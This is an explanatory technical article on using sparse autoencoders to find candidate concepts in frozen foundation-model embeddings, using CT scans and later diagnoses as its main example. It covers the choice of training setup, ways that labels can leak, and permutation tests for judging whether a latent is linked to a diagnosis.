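# Finding Concepts in Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders, and Testing Them with Permutation Nulls and Repeated Seeds

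## What is being looked for, and how it can go wrong

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a vector, meaning a list of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers have mostly used SAEs to study the inner workings of language models, but a newer use is to look for patterns in data. A large pretrained network converts each scan, slide, recording or document into a vector, an SAE breaks that vector into parts, and a researcher checks whether any part corresponds to something real, such as an early sign of disease or a wing marking that separates two subspecies. This is attractive because the researcher doesn't have to specify the sign or marking in advance. But a procedure that produces hundreds or thousands of parts will also produce some that only look meaningful, and much of the work is distinguishing these from the real ones.

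### From a CT scan to a vector

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, provide a running example. They collected 20,391 abdominal CT scans from 14,652 patients and looked for scan features associated with any of 141 diagnoses made one to four years later. Each diagnosis is a label, a fact about the input that the SAE does not see in training.

They used Merlin, a foundation model for CT, to turn scans into numbers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally using a training signal from the data themselves, that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues (*Merlin*, 2024) trained the model on 15,331 CTs, the radiologists' reports, and more than 1.8 million diagnosis codes from patient records, and evaluated it on 752 tasks.

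The encoder is the part of a foundation model that turns an input into vectors, called embeddings. Holland and colleagues kept Merlin's encoder frozen, which means they did not change its weights, the numbers set during training. The SAE can therefore bring out only what the embeddings already contain, and it cannot recover a sign that the encoder discarded. The SAE gets no labels, but Merlin's developers trained Merlin with diagnosis codes, so its embeddings carry information about disease partly by design.

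Many encoders cut an input into pieces, called tokens, and output one vector for each. The image encoder that Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) used in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* divides every picture into 256 patches. Pooling reduces these vectors to one, either by averaging them or by using the vector of a special summary token. The pooled embedding gives a researcher one vector per scan to relate to one diagnosis, but it loses detail. Averaging discards which patch contributed what, and if a lesion appears in only one of 256 patches, that patch has a weight of 1/256. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) pool after applying the SAE. They run it on every token of a document and keep each unit's highest activation, so a strong activation on a single token is not diluted.

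### Why one dimension carries several meanings

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why there is often no reason to expect a single dimension of an embedding to measure a concept such as fluid in the abdomen or the size of the spleen. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by the inverse of that matrix, can change every coordinate without changing what the network computes. Any meaning in the embedding must therefore lie in directions through the space, and the axes are only some of the many possible directions.

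A network may also have more features to store than dimensions to store them in. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They call this superposition, meaning that a representation holds more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. If larger networks do the same, this would help explain why some units have several unrelated meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a unit in an image classifier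 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with colours. Red, green and blue each have an arrow in the plane, 120 degrees apart: red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A colour with amounts r, g and b sits at r times the red arrow plus g times the green plus b times the blue. Because three amounts are mapped to only two coordinates, different colours can land on the same point. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on (1/3, 0), because the three arrows add up to zero and adding the same amount of each doesn't change the point. If at most two amounts can be nonzero and none can be negative, only one set of amounts gives each point.

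A sparse code assumes that only a few features are present in any one input, which can make them identifiable even when there are more features than dimensions. When that assumption is false, decoding can give a wrong answer with no sign of error. For example, decoding the salmon's point under the two-colour rule gives dark red. For larger dictionaries, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that recovery succeeds with high probability when the expected number of active features is at most of the order of d/log n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of features. Their proof covers features that are either on or off, and assumes that the feature directions are known and well spread.

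An SAE has to learn its directions, and the amount of each in every embedding, from the embeddings alone. The learned directions form its dictionary. Each direction belongs to a latent, a unit of the SAE whose activation gives the amount of that direction in a particular embedding and is zero for most inputs. If someone proposes that a latent stands for something in the world, such as abdominal fluid, the latent is a candidate concept until it has passed some tests.

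### From natural images to whole documents

Sparse coding is older than the networks people now apply it to. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field conjectured that a few descriptors out of a large set are enough to describe any given natural image. They fitted 192 patterns to small patches of outdoor photographs, aiming to rebuild each patch accurately while using few patterns. The fitted patterns were small, oriented and edge-like, similar to those that drive cells in the primary visual cortex. They also ran the algorithm on artificial images made from components they had chosen themselves, and it recovered those components. The same check isn't possible with real data, because nobody knows the true components.

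Researchers interested in superposition brought the idea to language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) fitted SAEs to the internal activations of small models. The latents scored higher on an automated measure of interpretability than random directions or the output of standard decompositions, though the advantage nearly vanished in the final layer. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of only 512 neurons.

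O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) extended SAEs to embeddings of whole inputs in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted SAEs to embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. One of their SAEs had 3,072 latents for embeddings of 1,536 dimensions and kept at most 16 active per abstract. Some latents corresponded to niche scientific topics and others to traits of the writing, such as humour. Because each document provides only one vector, the training set shrinks from billions of vectors to hundreds of thousands, and to about twenty thousand in the CT example. Bricken and colleagues had found that latents became subjectively sharper with more data, which is a reason for caution with small collections.

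### Discovery and confirmation

Suppose a radiologist already suspects that an enlarged spleen precedes liver cancer. They can mark the enlarged spleens in some scans, train a simple classifier to recognise them from the embeddings, and check whether the patients it picks out develop cancer more often. This is confirmation, which doesn't require an SAE. In open-ended discovery, the radiologist has only the scans and the later diagnoses, and wants to learn which signs to suspect.

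Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this difference to explain why SAEs have had mixed results. They argue that SAEs tend to do worse than simpler methods when a concept is an input to the task, but do well when it is the output. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have specified it as the answer. Such a concept can still be familiar. For example, everyone knows what surprise is, but it counts as an unknown concept for a researcher who does not know that surprising headlines attract clicks.

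The part of Peng and colleagues' argument that is unfavourable to SAEs is well documented. They review an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no text classification tasks, in which classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than classifiers built on the original vectors. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because an SAE reconstructs its input imperfectly and so loses information.

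The evidence that SAEs help find unknown concepts comes mainly from two studies. Movva and colleagues fitted an SAE to embeddings of texts such as news headlines, kept the latents that predicted an outcome such as reader engagement, and had a language model describe each one in words. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting. Movva also co-wrote the position paper, and the second study, on how a language model plans rhymes and does sums, used a close relative of the SAE. The distinction between known and unknown concepts is therefore a sensible way to sort the existing results, but the evidence for it is weaker than a direct comparison of the two kinds of task would provide. Peng and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs will prove useful for known concepts too.

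Their best argument is that an unreliable latent does limited damage, because once it has a description, a researcher can label the data for the described concept directly and stop using the SAE. This works for headlines, which a language model can read and label by the thousand, but less well for CT scans. Holland and colleagues could only call one of the latents they link to future disease an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern", and nobody can label scans for a sign that nobody can describe. The more novel the finding, the more researchers must rely on tests of the latent itself.

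Tests of discovery methods have a related weakness, because a new finding can't be checked against known answers. Beattie and colleagues therefore tested whether their method could rediscover known concepts. They trained an SAE on one set of photographs and checked whether its latents matched object classes that annotators had outlined in another set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-matching latents averaged 0.224 at picking out their classes, compared with 0.093 for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation. On butterflies, a ranking of latents identified known markings that distinguish mimic subspecies. Beattie and colleagues state that they have not yet shown that the method can discover something unknown.

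### Four meanings of "real"

Bricken and colleagues asked whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, and they took no side. For a particular CT latent, the question splits into smaller ones. "This latent is real" can mean that it is associated with the label beyond chance, that it depends on structure the encoder and dictionary have learned, that it recurs when the SAE is retrained, or that its name correctly describes what it represents. A latent can meet any one of these criteria and fail another.

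A latent might be more active in patients who later develop liver cancer. The null hypothesis is that the latent and the diagnosis are unrelated, and that the difference is due to who happened to be in the sample. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and a tiny p-value can accompany a link too weak to matter. The risk here is coincidence, and testing more pairs produces more coincidences. Holland and colleagues had 343 latents from the images and 141 diagnoses, which makes 48,363 pairs. If none of them had a genuine link, about 2,400 would still pass a threshold of 0.05.

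A link between a latent and a diagnosis can also be far stronger than chance without depending on anything the network learned. For example, a large volume of fluid in the abdomen changes the raw pixels of a scan. A network with random weights passes some of that change on to its output, and some random direction in the output will track it. Shuffling the diagnoses among the patients will not rule out such a latent, because its link with the diagnosis is real.

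In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) fitted SAEs to embeddings of CT and MRI images from a trained encoder and from the same encoder with random weights. The SAEs reconstructed up to 91.5 per cent of the variance in the random encoder's embeddings, within the range they reached for the trained one. But the random encoder's latents scored only 0.606 to 0.651 in recognising anatomy, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.907 for the trained encoder's full embeddings. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence of meaning. Scores above 0.5 also show that even an untrained encoder's embeddings retain some information about the label. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the same doubt about the SAE's dictionary. SAEs with parts frozen at random values came within 3 to 8 per cent of fully trained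 ones when a classifier could use five latents.

Whether a latent recurs depends on the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. The seed determines the SAE's starting weights and usually the order of the training data, so training on the same embeddings with a new seed may produce a different dictionary. One run might yield a single latent for abdominal fluid where another yields two, one for abdominal fluid with a scarred liver and one for abdominal fluid with fluid around the lungs. Beattie and colleagues cite earlier work that found limits to how stable dictionaries are across runs. A latent can therefore be an artefact of a single run. A p-value can't reveal this, because the test takes the latent as given and measures only its association with the label.

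A person or a language model usually names a latent by inspecting the inputs that activate it most. O'Neill and colleagues showed a language model the top five abstracts for each latent, along with some on which it was inactive. A name can fit the top five abstracts but fail to describe the latent's activity on the next five hundred. Even an accurate name can mislead about the disease if a confounder drives both the latent and the label. Holland and colleagues note that ascites (fluid in the abdomen) may appear to predict liver cancer because cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, causes the fluid and also raises the risk of cancer. They also found latents for tubes and drains. A drain latent could pass a shuffling test, disappear when the encoder is untrained and return with every seed, yet indicate only that the patient was already ill enough to need a drain.

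## From a frozen encoder to a dictionary of latents

Every study that fits an SAE to embeddings of whole inputs follows much the same steps. A researcher runs the frozen encoder on every input and stores the embeddings, pooling them if the encoder gives one vector per token. The researcher then sets some inputs aside for testing, normalises the vectors, trains the SAE, freezes it, and records each latent's activation on every input. Any test of a candidate concept uses only those activations, so a choice at an early step can create or remove a candidate before anyone tests it.

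### Preparing the embeddings

Holland and colleagues used three encoders. Merlin turned each CT volume into a vector of 2,048 numbers. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose text model, turned the findings section of the radiologist's report into 4,096 numbers. A model they built themselves turned the past year's laboratory test results into 768 numbers. They trained a separate SAE on each kind of embedding.

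They split the scans by patient, with 15,331 scans from 11,009 patients for training and 5,060 scans from 3,643 other patients for validation. They used the validation set to decide when to stop training. If one patient's scans were in both sets, an SAE that had only memorised that patient's anatomy would still do well in validation. Splitting by patient doesn't prevent overfitting to one hospital, for example to its scanners or the wording of its reports, so they also held out patients from a community hospital and the Mayo Clinic, along with another group from the original hospital.

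Normalisation subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Holland and colleagues computed both on the training set alone and applied them unchanged to all other data. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) show in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that whether an SAE works at all can depend on this step. Suppose one dimension is always close to 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a starting weight of +0.01 on that dimension gets about +10 from it on every input, and a latent with −0.01 gets about −10. These contributions far outweigh those from the other dimensions, so the first latent is always on and the second never is.

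Simon and colleagues use γ, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations, to measure the problem. For the simplest type of SAE, they derive that a share Φ(−4.26/γ) of latents start out unable to activate on any of 100,000 inputs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is almost zero at γ = 1 and about 39 per cent at γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the observed share. In an AlphaFold3 SAE that kept only the highest activations, subtracting the mean cut the share of latents inactive at the start from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent.

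### Pooling before or after the SAE

The model in *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) makes a summary token by adding an end marker to the text and taking the last layer's vector at that marker. Each position in this kind of model can draw only on the text before it, so only the end marker can draw on the whole report. How much of the report its vector captures depends on the encoder's training, and a minor finding mentioned once may leave little trace. The laboratory encoder instead averages its token vectors, which dilutes one abnormal result among dozens of normal ones.

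Merlin encodes each volume as a single vector. Blankemeier and colleagues tested it on scans from another hospital and found that it recognised conspicuous findings well, such as an enlarged spleen or fluid in the abdomen, but did worse on appendicitis, enlarged lymph nodes and free air, which depend on finer detail. Pooling a volume into one vector may lose small local signs, which would explain the difference. But such signs are also harder for any encoder to learn, so pooling may not be the cause.

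The alternative is to run the SAE on every token and pool its activations afterwards, as Jiang and colleagues do with documents. Duan, Naik and colleagues (2027), in *CADENCE*, do the same with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Their encoder splits each of 12 channels into 100 pieces of a tenth of a second, giving 1,200 tokens. They keep each latent's highest activation over the recording so that a brief event, such as an extra heartbeat, still shows. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, works with texts such as survey answers and records only whether a latent is active on any token (1) or not (0), because he considers the meaning of an activation's size poorly understood so far.

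Taking the maximum discards how long or how widely a latent was active, and it lets errors accumulate. If a latent fires by mistake on one token in a thousand, independently each time, it will be on in 70 per cent of recordings with 1,200 tokens. Carlson's yes-or-no version is the most vulnerable to these errors because it counts a faint activation as much as a strong one. Long texts will also appear to contain more concepts than short ones. A token-level SAE can also miss a slight shift spread across every token, which may be too weak to activate a latent on any of them but would survive averaging.

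### The equations

For a normalised embedding x of d numbers, an SAE with n latents computes

a = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Da + c

The matrix E and the vector b make up the SAE encoder. Each row of E belongs to one latent, and multiplying it by x gives a score for how well the embedding matches that latent. The function f sets most of the scores to zero, and its output is the vector of activations, a. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one latent's direction in the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector c. Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small on average.

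Without some restriction on its activations, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy every embedding perfectly by assigning one latent to each dimension, which would achieve nothing. Sparsity pushes the SAE towards directions that recur across inputs.

Even with sparsity, reconstruction error doesn't fully determine what the latents should be. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. One direction for the pair reconstructs the data as well as two would. Holland and colleagues found an image latent that combines fluid in the abdomen, fluid around the lungs and swelling throughout the body, which often occur in the same patients. They say it is unclear whether mixed latents like this come from the encoder, the SAE or the way findings cluster in patients.

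### Keeping the activations sparse

Early SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, used a ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and added an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations times a constant λ:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Larger values of λ leave fewer latents active. But shrinking the activations also lowers the penalty, even when the same latents stay active, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Suppose an embedding is 5 times one latent's direction, which has length 1. If the latent's activation is a, the loss is (5 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 2, the activation is 4 instead of 5, and any component weaker than 1, which might include a faint early sign of disease, gets an activation of 0.

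TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the K highest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. But a healthy patient and a patient with a dozen findings then get the same number of active latents. In the second patient, a latent for mild abdominal fluid might rank just below the cut-off and be set to zero, so a zero from a TopK SAE doesn't always mean that the concept is absent.

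BatchTopK ranks the scores of a whole batch of B inputs together and keeps the B × K highest. K is therefore the average number of latents per input, and a complicated input can use more than a simple one. If a new scan were encoded this way, its activations would depend on which other scans were in the batch. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) avoids this by switching after training to a fixed threshold, the K-th highest activation averaged over the data.

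The Matryoshka SAE changes the loss and can be combined with TopK. Holland and colleagues used both, with four nested dictionaries:

L = ¼(‖x − x̂₁₂₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₅₁₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₈₁₉₂‖²)

Here x̂₁₂₈ is the reconstruction from the first 128 latents alone, and so on up to the full set. The purpose is to limit feature splitting, in which a wide dictionary replaces a broad latent with several narrow ones. TopK encourages splitting because a single latent for "abdominal fluid with a scarred liver" takes one of the K places, whereas separate latents for the fluid and the scarring take two, and a wide dictionary has room for many such combinations. Splitting makes discovery harder because each narrow latent covers fewer patients, so a link between abdominal fluid and a later disease may be spread over several latents, each too rare to show it. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first 128 latents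 have to give a rough reconstruction by themselves, which favours broad patterns, and the later ones add detail. Holland and colleagues found that this version generalised better to another hospital than plain TopK.

### Dead latents

A dead latent is one that never activates. It has no effect on the reconstruction, so training has no information with which to improve it. A latent can be dead because its score is negative on every input or, under TopK, never among the K highest.

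A common remedy for dead latents is an auxiliary loss, an extra term that trains them to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. Simon and colleagues found that it helps latents whose scores are positive but too low, and does little for those whose scores are always negative. Centring the data fixes most of the always-negative ones. The remaining dead latents tend to occur where the embeddings vary mainly along a few directions, since latents pointing elsewhere rarely get a high score. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports the same pattern in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, where layers whose activations span fewer effective dimensions have more dead latents. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation doesn't fix this, because dimensions with equal variance can still be correlated.

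A dictionary can also be too wide for its data. *ELROND* (2026), a study of an image generator, trained SAEs of six widths on the same 50,000 vectors. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, 1,497 (73 per cent) were active on at least one input, compared with 9,228 (14 per cent) in the SAE with 65,536. A 32-fold increase in width gave only about six times as many active latents.

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how long one waits for it to fire. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) counts a latent as dead once it has stayed out of the top K for 5 million embeddings. Holland and colleagues trained on at most 2 million embeddings (1,000 steps of 2,000 each), so under that rule none of their latents could have been declared dead before training ended. Anyone who trains on a small collection with an auxiliary loss for dead latents has to shorten the waiting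 period, or the loss will never switch on. Some latents that appear dead are only rarely active. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, BatchTopK SAEs and especially Matryoshka ones had more dead latents when few could be active at once, but many of those latents still fired occasionally.

### Choosing width and sparsity

The researcher chooses the width n, which is not an estimate of how many concepts the data contain. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the vectors from a medical image model. The narrowest gave broad, less specific latents, and the widest gave more splitting and more dead latents, so the researchers chose the middle width. *From Black Box to Biomarker* (2025) used only 64 latents for a speech model of Parkinson's disease, because the collection was small and each recording gave one vector.

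Width also affects how often a latent matches a label by chance. In *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) look for the latents that best track particular cell types in tissue. Their dictionaries range from 6,144 to 20,480 latents, depending on the encoder. A wider dictionary has more candidates for the best match, so they sort each encoder's latents into 3,000 groups before comparing the encoders.

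Park and colleagues found that, on embeddings of text passages, a larger K improved reconstruction but made individual latents harder to interpret. Raising K from 32 to 128 cut the reconstruction error from 19 to 11 per cent of the error from always predicting the average embedding. To test interpretability, they showed a language model nine passages that strongly activated a latent and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Its accuracy fell from 86 per cent at K = 32 to 76 per cent at K = 128, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Researchers who want latents that people can name therefore have a reason to choose a smaller K, even though the reconstruction is worse.

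Holland and colleagues tried five values of K from 5 to 80 with a plain TopK SAE and two Matryoshka versions. Reconstruction improved little beyond K = 40, and they used that value with 8,192 latents for all three kinds of data.

### How far 15,331 scans go

With 15,331 training scans and 8,192 latents, there are about 1.9 scans per latent. Each scan activates 40 latents, for a total of 613,240 activations. If these were spread evenly, each latent would fire on about 75 scans, or one in 205. The SAE would have to learn a direction in 2,048 dimensions from those 75 examples, each with up to 39 other latents also active. The matrices E and D of the image SAE contain 33.6 million weights, more than the 31.4 million numbers in the training embeddings. Training can pass over the same scans up to 130 times, so stopping when the validation error no longer improves is an important safeguard against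 memorisation.

Token-level data are far more plentiful. Duan and colleagues also used 8,192 latents, but they took 60 tokens from each of about 150,000 ECGs, which gave them roughly 9 million vectors, or 1,100 per latent. An average of 128 latents were active per token, so each latent would fire about 140,000 times if all were used equally. These figures somewhat overstate the amount of independent data, since 60 tokens from one ECG aren't 60 independent examples. Similarly, Vilars and colleagues' 1.29 million tissue patches came from only 99 slides. Duan and colleagues still had 18 ECGs per latent, about ten times the number of scans per latent in the CT study.

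Pooled data are scarce only when the inputs are hard to get. Park and colleagues trained on one vector for each of 8.8 million text passages, but no hospital has that many abdominal CT scans. Carlson avoids the problem by using an SAE that others have already trained on a language model, so he can study experiments with a few hundred participants. Researchers working with a specialised encoder such as Merlin will usually have to train their own SAE.

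Holland and colleagues continued with fewer than half of the 8,192 latents in each SAE. The table below gives the number kept for each, and its last column assumes that the other latents never fired.

| Data | Embedding dimensions | Latents kept | Share of 8,192 | Mean firings per kept latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 4,096 | 3,315 | 40% | about 185 |
| Images | 2,048 | 343 | 4% | about 1,790 |
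| Laboratory results | 768 | 627 | 8% | about 980 |

This selection came before any comparison with diagnoses. Holland and colleagues give no rule for discarding latents when they describe the training, but they count the "alive" ones when they compare configurations, so the missing latents were most likely dead. A large mean is an unlikely cause of the dead latents because of the normalisation. Possible causes are that the embeddings vary along too few directions, that there are too few scans, and that the loss Holland and colleagues describe has no auxiliary term. The Matryoshka loss may also contribute, because three quarters of the latents, those after the first 2,048, appear in only one of its four terms.

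In all three cases the working dictionary has fewer latents than the embedding has dimensions, whereas an SAE is usually pictured as having many more. The image latents are also less specific than the nominal width suggests. The average one fires on about 12 per cent of scans, compared with half a per cent if the SAE used every latent in the full dictionary equally often. This fits Holland and colleagues' remark that the text embeddings gave finer-grained concepts than the image embeddings, even though a report only summarises the images.

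The SAEs nevertheless accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance in each kind of embedding. They also kept most of the information about future disease, though how much varied with the type of data. On held-out patients, predictions of the 141 diagnoses from the image latents scored 0.73 on average (guessing scores 0.5), the same as predictions from the full embeddings. For laboratory data the score fell from 0.73 to 0.71, and for reports from 0.72 to 0.63. The report SAE thus lost over a third of the improvement over guessing, even though it failed to reconstruct less than a tenth of the variance. This can happen because squared error treats all variation alike, whether or not it is related to disease.

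### Why the SAE should not see the labels

Holland and colleagues looked for links between latents and diagnoses at the same hospital that supplied the SAE's training scans. Testing on training data is less of a problem here than it usually is in machine learning, because the SAE's training used only the embeddings, not the diagnoses. Swapping two patients' diagnoses would have left every latent unchanged. A test can therefore treat the activations as fixed and measure whether their association with the diagnoses is stronger than expected by chance.

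Carlson sets a stricter condition, that the whole procedure for measuring concepts be statistically independent of the dataset under study. This rules out training the SAE on the same texts, even without labels. He wants to estimate quantities in a wider population, such as how often a concept appears in people's answers, and his theory requires that one person's measurements don't depend on who else was in the sample. He also argues against keeping only the latents that predict an outcome, because this narrows the search, gives the researcher another choice to manipulate, and can remove latents that a treatment strongly affects but that explain little of the overall variation.

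Labels can also influence the activations through the choice of K or n. Suppose a researcher trains 15 SAEs and keeps the one that best predicts liver cancer. A different SAE might have won if the diagnoses had been shuffled among patients, so the activations now depend on the labels. If each SAE had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a false link, the chance that at least one did would be 54 per cent. SAEs trained on the same embeddings resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but an ordinary test would still understate it. The researcher can avoid this by choosing K from the reconstruction error, making the choice on separate patients, or repeating the choice each time the labels are shuffled.

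Holland and colleagues compared 15 configurations, partly on how well each predicted the 141 diagnoses and how well it generalised to the community hospital. They cite generalisation as one reason for their choice, but elsewhere they say that data from that hospital played no part in discovery or training, which seems inconsistent. The community hospital is therefore not a completely untouched test, though the effect is probably small, since choosing one of 15 configurations by an average over 141 diagnoses can do little to favour any particular latent. Their released software instead selects a configuration by reconstruction on validation data, which needs no labels.

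A more serious way for the labels to leak is through the encoder. According to *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), Merlin's developers divided their scans into 15,331 for training, 5,060 for validation and 5,137 for testing. Holland and colleagues' sets are the same sizes and come from the same hospital and years, so they are almost certainly the same scans. Merlin was therefore trained on diagnosis codes from the same scans later used to train the SAE. If it memorised some of those codes, a latent could be linked to a patient's illnesses without any visible sign in the image. Any leak would be indirect, because Holland and colleagues study diagnoses made at least a year after the scan and exclude patients who already had the disease, but an illness on record at the time of the scan often predicts the next one. The links that held up in the 5,137 test scans and at the other hospitals are safer evidence,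 since Merlin never trained on those patients.

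## Shuffling the labels: the permutation test for one latent

Once an SAE is frozen, testing a candidate concept means comparing two columns of a table in which each row is a patient. One column holds the latent's activation on the patient's scan, and the other holds a label, such as whether the patient later developed liver cancer. The average activation will nearly always differ a little between patients with and without the cancer, because no two groups of patients are identical. A permutation test estimates how often a difference as large as the real one would arise by chance. The researcher shuffles the label column many times, which breaks any link between the columns but leaves the values in each unchanged.

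A textbook method such as the t-test computes its p-value from a formula that needs roughly normal data or large groups. SAE activations are zero for most inputs and occasionally large, and a rare diagnosis may have only a few dozen cases. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) explain in *Permutation inference for the general linear model* that a permutation test does not require normal data.

### The procedure

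1. Choose a score that measures how strongly the latent is linked to the label.
2. Compute the score with the real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels B times, leaving the activations in place, and compute the score each time.
4. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. Call this number b.
5. Report p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

Suppose a latent's activations are 5, 4 and 2 in three patients who developed a disease and 3, 0 and 0 in three who did not. The means differ by 2.67. There are 20 ways to assign the three disease labels to the six patients, and only one other assignment, to the patients with 5, 4 and 3, gives a difference at least as large. Counting the real assignment, that makes two out of 20, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. With 15 patients in each group there are about 155 million assignments, so researchers normally draw a random sample of them.

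The test takes little compute because the activations never change, so Holland and colleagues need to compute them only once for each scan. They can also use each shuffle of the labels to test all the latents.

Any score will work if larger values mean a stronger link. The difference in mean activation is the simplest, but a few very large activations can dominate it. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the activations rank. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher activation than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. The odds ratio uses only whether the latent is active, dividing the odds of disease among patients in whom it is active by the odds among the rest.

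These scores can give very different impressions of the same latent. If a latent is active in 20 per cent of patients with the disease and 5 per cent of the others, its odds ratio is 4.75. If all its non-zero activations are equal, its AUROC is only 0.575, because most comparisons are ties at zero. The permutation test still gives both scores the same p-value. Shuffling doesn't change how many patients have the disease or how many have an active latent, so both scores depend only on how many patients have both, and both rise with that number.

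A latent can also mark a class by being inactive on it. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) fits SAEs to embeddings of satellite pixels and allows for this by folding the AUROC, which means replacing any value A below 0.5 with 1 − A. A folded score can't fall below 0.5, so its average over shuffles is above 0.5. A folded real score is therefore comparable only with shuffled scores that are folded too.

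Dividing the difference in means by the latent's standard deviation can mislead a researcher who is looking for the largest score among many latents. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a study of language models, reports that noise dominated the standard deviations under shuffled labels, so the standardised score was larger with random labels than with real ones. By contrast, the largest raw difference over all latents was 31.55 with the real labels and averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles, none of which reached the real value.

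### Why the formula adds one

*Permutation p-values should never be zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that b/B, the share of shuffles that match or beat the real score, is too small an estimate of the p-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the real labels are one more random arrangement, so the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 real and shuffled scores. It ranks first with probability 1/(B + 1), so with 100 shuffles, b will be zero by chance in one of every 101 tests on average. In those tests b/B gives p = 0, which would mean that the result could not have happened by chance.

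| Shuffles (B) | Shuffles at least as good (b) | b/B | (b + 1)/(B + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0198 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.0900 | 0.0990 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 0.0490 | 0.0500 |

For a single test with 1,000 shuffles, the difference is less than 0.001 and rarely matters. Some studies still use the plain fraction, including *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026), which compares frozen image encoders on 37 photographs. The error grows with fewer shuffles. A researcher who draws 20 shuffles and rejects the null when b/B is at most 0.05 will reject it whenever b is 0 or 1. When the null is true, this happens in 2 of 21 tests, or 9.5 per cent.

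The error becomes serious when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a plain fraction of exactly zero, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. Under the same conditions, the 48,363 pairs of latents and diagnoses in the CT study would produce about 48 such zeros.

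The formula also limits how small a p-value can be. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) used a frozen encoder called REVE to embed 9,712 four-second pieces of electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity) from 23 children with epilepsy. Zare trained a classifier on the embeddings to recognise seizures, testing it each time on a child left out of the training. The procedure is the same as for a single latent, although here it tests a whole classifier. The average AUROC was 0.793 with the real labels. Over 100 shuffles it averaged 0.502, with a standard deviation of 0.010, and no shuffle reached 0.793. The p-value is therefore 1/101, or 0.0099, which is the smallest that 100 shuffles can give.

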